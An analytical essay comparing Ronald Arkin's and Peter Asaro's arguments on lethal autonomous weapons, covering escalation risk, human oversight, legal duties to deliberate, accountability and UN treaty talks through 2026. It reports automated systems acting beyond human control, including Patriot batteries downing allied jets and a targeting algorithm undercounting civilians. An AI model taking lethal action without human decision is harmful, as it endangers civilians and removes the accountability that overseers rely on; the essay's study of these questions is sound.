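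This seems right about the soldier but less clearly so about the general. An army that sends ten thousand nineteen-year-olds to war can be nearly certain that some will commit crimes, and people don't usually think this alone makes it wrong to send them. If the general has another way to win the same battle with fewer civilian deaths, Arkin can fairly ask why the general shouldn't use it.

### Whether fewer violations would mean fewer deaths

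A robot could obey the law perfectly and still kill civilians, as the simulated drone might have killed the people in the taxi. Robots could also make each attack safer but lead an army to attack more often. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill someone in 4 of every 1,000 attacks and robots do so in 2. If having robots leads the army to make 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000, there would be 6 wrongful killings instead of 4.

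Asaro argued that without drones, the United States would have found it very hard to carry out lethal operations in Pakistan, because it would have had to get Pakistan's open consent, fight a wider war or risk losing commandos. In 2012 he added that automated systems might start or escalate a conflict that no leader had chosen. He compared this risk to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send the Dow Jones index down about 1,000 points.

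Asaro thought such systemic risks were probably much larger than the safety gains in the cases engineers design for, but he admitted they were hard to measure, so his conclusion is also hard to establish. His argument still shifts some of the burden of proof back to Arkin, whose fourth premise is about total deaths, while his proposed improvement is in how each attack is carried out.

### Whether the machine could just advise

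If a machine judged targets better than soldiers, using it only as an adviser, as Asaro proposes, would keep much of the benefit Arkin wants. Arkin (2015) himself welcomed research on ethical advisers for soldiers.

Advice is useful only if there is time to act on it. Sparrow notes that air combat can depend on decisions made within seconds, that an enemy would probably attack communication satellites early in a major war, and that submarines must stay silent before and during combat. A weapon that needs human permission to act loses much of its military value in these settings.

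Asaro answered the argument about speed as he had for Star Wars, by comparing probabilities. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack too fast for people to answer, and a 1 in 100 chance that an automatic system causes an equal disaster by mistake, then automating the response makes everyone less safe. Automatic weapons have made mistakes, as in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 after mistaking them for enemy missiles. But the argument is weaker for air combat, where the emergency may come every day and a malfunction wouldn't cause a global catastrophe.

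Arkin's first reason supports Asaro's position on the killings Arkin most wants to prevent. If a robot at a checkpoint can wait because nobody dies when it is destroyed, it can often wait for a person to look at the pictures. The exceptions are when someone else is in danger, such as a patrol under sniper fire, or when the robot has lost contact.

Under Asaro's rule, a robot that has lost contact would have to hold its fire. That could lose a battle, but it doesn't in itself kill civilians, so the risk of losing contact is mainly a military argument for autonomy. It becomes a humanitarian argument if the army uses a worse weapon instead, such as an ordinary cruise missile. A robot out of contact would also have to rely on its onboard computer. The three small models that Li and colleagues ran on a laptop complied with only 31% to 38.5% of the legal constraints and took about half a minute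 to decide.

AI systems that only advise soldiers can also fail. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the Israeli military in Gaza used insufficiently tested AI systems to recommend targets. One algorithm estimated how many civilians an attack might affect by counting phones through nearby cell towers. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. A conscientious officer who relied on that estimate could approve a strike on a building full of children, believing it was nearly empty.

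### The argument from precision weapons

Arkin supports his suggestion of a duty to use robots partly by comparing them with guided bombs. By his account, Human Rights Watch argued in 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, that using precision-guided munitions in urban areas was a moral imperative. In 2012 the organization called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Arkin found this contradictory, because nobody had yet done the research to determine whether such weapons would protect civilians better.

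Asaro agrees that an attacker who can choose between a guided bomb and carpet bombing ought to choose the guided bomb, other things being equal. But he says precision makes more ethical conduct possible but doesn't guarantee it. Someone can aim a very accurate bomb at a hospital, so we still have to judge the person who chooses the weapon and the target.

So Human Rights Watch didn't strictly contradict itself. It could want more accurate bombs and still want people to decide where they go. But if it wanted accurate bombs in order to save civilians, Arkin can reply that the same reason would favour any weapon that saved more of them. To support a ban on such a weapon, Human Rights Watch would need some further objection to letting the machine decide.

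### The 2015 exchange

Arkin restated his case in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, in December 2015. Stephen Goose argued for a ban in the same issue. Arkin wrote that he did not favour lethal autonomous weapons, but found the current level of civilian deaths "utterly and wholly unacceptable". He proposed using robots alongside soldiers, with a human able to override them, for narrow jobs such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarized zone. He also suggested that weapons could decide when not to fire, as a smarter cruise missile might. Asaro's principle would allow such a missile if a person had ordered the strike and the missile could only call it off.

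Bjarte Østvold, a reader in Oslo, made much the same point in a published letter. He wrote that Arkin's reasons would equally support automatic safeguards on weapons that people control. He also objected that Arkin assumed both that only benevolent forces would use the robots and that those forces could not corrupt the robots' moral performance.

Arkin admitted in 2013 that robots used without suitable precautions could make violations worse. His forecast of fewer deaths applies to armies that want to obey the law and will keep the governor switched on even when it restricts them. An army that wants to terrorize a town could load different rules into the same robot, and the army would no longer need soldiers willing to carry out the attack. Arkin could answer that such an army might build its robots whether or not he did his research. That is a reason to doubt that stopping his work would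 help much, but it doesn't show that spreading the technology would save lives overall.

Østvold suggested that Arkin survey civilian victims of war crimes about whether they wanted such weapons. Sparrow had considered a similar idea after another scholar claimed that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to attacks by the Pakistani army. He thought their preference, even if real, could not count as consent, because they were choosing between two ways for someone else to put their lives at risk and had not been offered the option of refusing both.

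## Whether the law requires a human to decide, and whether a treaty should say so

Asaro would keep a person in charge of each attack even if a robot had outperformed soldiers on every test. People often confuse whether a machine could make decisions about killing well enough with whether it should make them at all. Asaro separates these questions in his 2012 article and bases his own argument on the second. He thinks people who argue only about what machines can do will just be waiting for clever programmers to succeed.

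### From a duty to deliberate to a human decision

Asaro reads the legal principles of distinction and proportionality as imposing a duty to deliberate, so an attacker must consider the lives that may be lost before attacking. He doesn't think the law sets out a calculation whose answer any person or machine could supply. On his reading, an officer who rolls dice to decide whether to bomb a house breaks the law even if the house turns out to hold only enemy fighters.

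Asaro then argues that this duty falls on human beings. The law was written for them, and it calls on combatants to reflect on what they are about to do and to show compassion.

The last step in Asaro's argument is about delegation. A general can pass the authority to use force down to a colonel, and the colonel can pass it on to a private, but each of them can answer for what he does, and each must oversee the people below him. Because a machine can't answer for anything, Asaro concludes that nobody can delegate this authority to one. A better test score wouldn't make the machine responsible, because it only measures how often the machine is right.

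Asaro supports his argument with a comparison to the courts. He thinks that if a court replaced its judges with a program, defendants would lose the right to question the rules and how they apply, even if the program made fewer mistakes.

The comparison seems weaker in war. The law lets the enemy kill a soldier in a trench without a hearing because he is a combatant, and the artillery crew that kills him may never know who was there. Asaro could answer that somebody still decided to shell the trench. But on that answer, the law requires a human only to decide on the attack, not to consider each person who dies in it.

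### A man on a roof with a phone

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. To show how much judgment this rule takes, Asaro uses the three tests in guidance that the Red Cross published in 2009. He doesn't work through a case, but an example would be a man in ordinary clothes who stands on a roof, watching an army convoy drive through a town and talking on his phone.

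- Threshold of harm: the act must be likely to damage a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. The man passes this test if he is telling fighters how many trucks are coming, but not if he is complaining to his brother about the traffic.
- Direct causation: the act must be likely to cause the harm in one step, or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. A phone call doesn't blow up a truck. But if a bomber round the corner is waiting for the man's word, the call is part of the ambush. If he is only helping someone keep a general record of army movements, it probably isn't.
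- Belligerent nexus: the act must be meant to help one side in the war and hurt the other. Suppose the man is telling his cousins that a rival family's car is just behind the convoy, so that they can shoot at it. People may well die, but this is violence between civilians and not part of the war.

Soldiers may treat him as a target only if he passes all three tests, and the law still limits how much force they use. Every version of the story looks the same from a drone. Asaro says that telling them apart takes an understanding of tactics, causes, and the social and psychological situation the man is acting in. He says the Red Cross calls these tests guidelines because they help a moral agent through several layers of interpretation. The passage he quotes makes a stronger claim than he does, that together the tests "permit a reliable distinction".

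The example is good evidence that distinction takes interpretation, but much weaker evidence that only a human can interpret, since a marksman with the same view who didn't know the town would also be guessing.

Asaro has a partial answer. He thinks the person who decides must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and the relevant information, and must be accountable for the decision. An operator who has to approve 90 targets in half an hour gets 20 seconds for each. Asaro says that an operator in this position may be no better than an automaton, and that it is irresponsible to design systems that put people there.

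This makes his demand stricter than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests, and it would rule out some attacks that people approve today. It also weakens one of Arkin's arguments. Arkin wrote in 2013 that battle was becoming too fast for soldiers to make sound decisions. Asaro holds that if an army has degraded its people's decisions to the level of a machine's, that doesn't justify lowering the standard. But an army doesn't set the pace alone, and an enemy may attack too quickly for anyone to deliberate.

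### Whether the text requires a human or only assumes one

Asaro says the law implicitly requires human judgment. The best textual support for this claim comes from the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which points out that some of the rules on precautions expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that machines may do only technical tasks.

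It is hard to know how much this wording proves, because in 1977 the drafters had only humans to address. Suppose an old traffic law says that whoever drives a car must look both ways at a crossing. The law assumes a human driver, but it doesn't follow that lawmakers meant to forbid self-driving cars, which they had never imagined.

Even at face value, the phrase is not enough to support Asaro's argument. A commander who orders a robot to clear a building has planned and decided upon an attack. The ICRC itself says that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon, including one that then selects its own targets. Suppose the robot shoots six people in different rooms over ten minutes. Arkin could call this one attack, which the commander judged beforehand. Asaro would say there were six uses of force and that each needed its own decision. The legal text fits both readings, and I think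 most of the legal disagreement between the two men is about which one is right.

The ICRC leans towards Asaro, because it wants people to assess each attack in its context. But it describes autonomous weapons that armies already use, such as close-in guns that shoot down missiles, without calling the weapons themselves unlawful, and it treats the limits armies place on them as helping armies comply with the law.

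Asaro calls human review a moral requirement and, "in many important instances", a legal one. Near the end he writes that killing without human reason and compassion "should be illegal", which suggests he does not think the law already clearly forbids it. The law seems to require human judgment from whoever launches an attack, but it is unsettled whether it also requires a new judgment about each target the weapon then finds. That uncertainty is a good reason for someone with Asaro's views to want a treaty.

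### Anderson and Waxman's objection

Anderson and Waxman, legal scholars whom Asaro criticizes, think that arguments like his rest on a bare moral principle. In the passage he quotes, they describe the view that removing humans from the firing decision is wrong in itself, however well the machine performs. They find this view hard to answer because it ends in a principle "that one either accepts or does not".

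Asaro replies that the principle is found in the laws of war, in due process and in the structure of law generally, which requires a human legal agent whether or not it also requires a moral one. He adds that a killing is legitimate only if it isn't arbitrary, and that nothing can guarantee this without human control and responsibility.

This does give a doubter some reasons, so the objection isn't quite fair. But the reasons are most persuasive to people who already think human judgment is part of the law's purpose. Asaro himself says the ultimate goal of the laws of war is to protect people who aren't fighting, along with restricting certain weapons and methods. Someone who cares mainly about protection can see human judgment as a means to it, and give it up for a better one. The point about arbitrariness won't persuade them much either, since a machine that applied the law consistently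 would be less arbitrary than a frightened soldier, at least in the everyday sense.

### What AI has changed since 2012

Legal judgment, Asaro wrote, means considering incompatible and even contradictory perspectives and drawing insight from them. He also made the factual claim that no known algorithm could do this and that such an algorithm might well be impossible.

Asaro's view of what computers can do is out of date. A current language model can argue that a man on a roof is a lookout, argue that he isn't, and then explain which case is stronger. People may disagree about whether this is insight, but it is very different from following the fixed rules Asaro had in mind, or from playing chess, his example of what computers do well. The models tested in WARBENCH handled conflicting battlefield reports badly, but those conflicts were about facts, and a later model may do better.

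Asaro wrote that no level of performance should make an automated system an acceptable replacement for the human who decides about another person's rights. Better AI can't refute that principle, but it can remove one reason many people had for agreeing with it, which was that machines plainly couldn't do the job. The principle would then rest on responsibility and on the value of a human decision in itself.

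### Arkin's answers

Arkin replies that a robot on a narrow mission needs only bounded morality, not the full moral faculties of a human. A robot guarding a demilitarized zone that no civilian may enter, for example, rarely has to work out whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities. It would still have to recognize a deserter walking across with his hands up, which Arkin admits is an unsolved problem.

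Arkin's appeal to bounded morality concerns what machines can do, so it doesn't answer Asaro's principle. His best reply to the principle is about responsibility. He agrees that robots have no moral agency and thinks this makes them like any other weapon, so a human must always bear responsibility for their use, whether a soldier, commander, policymaker, industrialist or scientist. On this view, a commander who sends a robot has used a weapon rather than delegated anything.

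Asaro doubts that responsibility can be assigned so easily. Suppose a commander sends out a robot in good faith, after it has passed every test, and it kills a platoon that is trying to surrender. Arkin can say that the commander is responsible, but a criminal court usually has to find a guilty state of mind, and this commander neither wanted nor expected the killings. Asaro warned that such systems could shield commanders from responsibility for what would otherwise have been a war crime, and that a robot might behave so unpredictably that blaming its operator would be unfair.

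The same thing can happen when an ordinary missile goes astray, and people don't usually conclude that missiles are unlawful. The difference is one of degree, because a missile fault is rare and engineers can often trace it, while a robot that interprets sensor data could make bad choices without any fault that an investigator could find. Arkin's rule that a human is always responsible would need a law that makes commanders liable for such choices.

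### A ban or a moratorium

Asaro's treaty would prohibit taking a human life without an informed and considered human decision in each use of force. He notes that this would be new in arms control, because earlier treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects rather than how people decide to use them. He would apply the same principle to policing, border control and guarding prisoners.

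Arkin thought a ban premature, and in 2013 he also doubted that anyone could enforce one. He compared it to trying to ban artillery, and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. He thought existing law, at least at first glance, covered autonomous weapons adequately. He also thought their use was inevitable, perhaps unless international law forbade it. Asaro rejects the claim of inevitability. He pointed out that electric cars had existed for a century, yet few people in 2012 would have called the switch to them inevitable.

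Yet in the same essay, Arkin also supported a call for a moratorium from Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and said he was "not averse" to an outright ban. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because he wanted armies to wait until the weapons met international standards but didn't want governments to rule them out before anyone knew whether they could meet those standards.

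Arkin's objection about enforcement is harder to reconcile with this. If states can't enforce a permanent ban, it isn't clear how they would enforce a temporary one, and he admitted that even a moratorium was hard to imagine. Asaro says only that a ban should be no harder to implement than other arms treaties. That seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, because inspectors checking compliance with his treaty would have to find out whether a person had really considered an attack, which is harder than counting missiles.

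In December 2015 Arkin went further and backed a moratorium on developing the technology as well as deploying it. He can't have meant all development, because he called for a robust research programme in the same article. His position was clearer by October 2020. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, a Boston Globe opinion piece, Arkin (2020) wanted research to continue but no release into war until the weapons had shown humanitarian benefits. If the technology couldn't reduce harm to civilians, he wrote, governments should ban it. He also argued that opponents could find a way forward, and cited as evidence the 2019 roadmap he had written with researchers of "radically differing points of view", including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

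On the Carnegie Council podcast that year, Asaro was still calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. In practice the two men's demands overlapped quite a lot by then, since both wanted to keep untested autonomous weapons off the battlefield. But if a robot passed the test, Arkin would let armies start using it, carefully and for narrow missions, while Asaro would let them use it only to advise a person.

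### How far states have accepted the principle

Many governments and institutions now endorse something close to Asaro's principle. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a treaty by 2026. According to *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, they said that "human control must be retained in life and death decisions". On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the version passed in committee a month earlier asked negotiators to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations, which falls short of endorsing the treaty Asaro wants.

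The negotiators meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. By summer 2026 their expert group had a draft text with a clause requiring human judgment and control. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the clause but proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Under that rule, an autonomous weapon could not target a bus that had recently carried troops, because the bus might now be carrying civilians.

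The ICRC's rules are narrower than what Asaro wants. They would allow an autonomous weapon to find and sink a warship with two hundred sailors aboard, without anyone having decided to attack that particular ship. The ICRC opposes using such weapons against people partly because it predicts they would be unlawful in practice. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which they wouldn't create a significant risk of violations, especially against people who are wounded or surrendering. Arkin could accept that prediction as a challenge for engineers, but Asaro would still object if they met it.

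Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the expert group adopted a heavily weakened version of the draft report in September. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his account is partisan, though detailed. At the review conference in November, a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The proposal was then changed to a "framework protocol", and later to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the text still included a proposal to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, that phrase had been removed after Russia objected, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

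ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules. Three days later, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

The United States has moved away from Asaro's principle, or at least declined to be bound by it. In 2012 Asaro wrote that American policy was to keep a human in the loop for lethal force, though the military was already discussing a human "on the loop" who would supervise several systems at once. That November, a Pentagon directive restricted some classes of lethal robots, and Arkin called it a "quasi-moratorium". The directive called for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but did not require a person to decide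 on each attack. Before the 2026 conference, The Straits Times reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) that both countries looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. The Associated Press says both want more freedom to develop such weapons.

Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to make one outside the Convention. The countries most likely to build the weapons could refuse to sign it. Asaro answered this objection in 2012 by arguing that the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions haven't eliminated either weapon but have made both harder to produce at a profit and to use without repercussions. Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatize. A company that gives up landmines has to close a production line, but one that gives up autonomous weapons could go on selling the same drone with a setting that requires a person's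 approval, which the buyer might be able to switch off.
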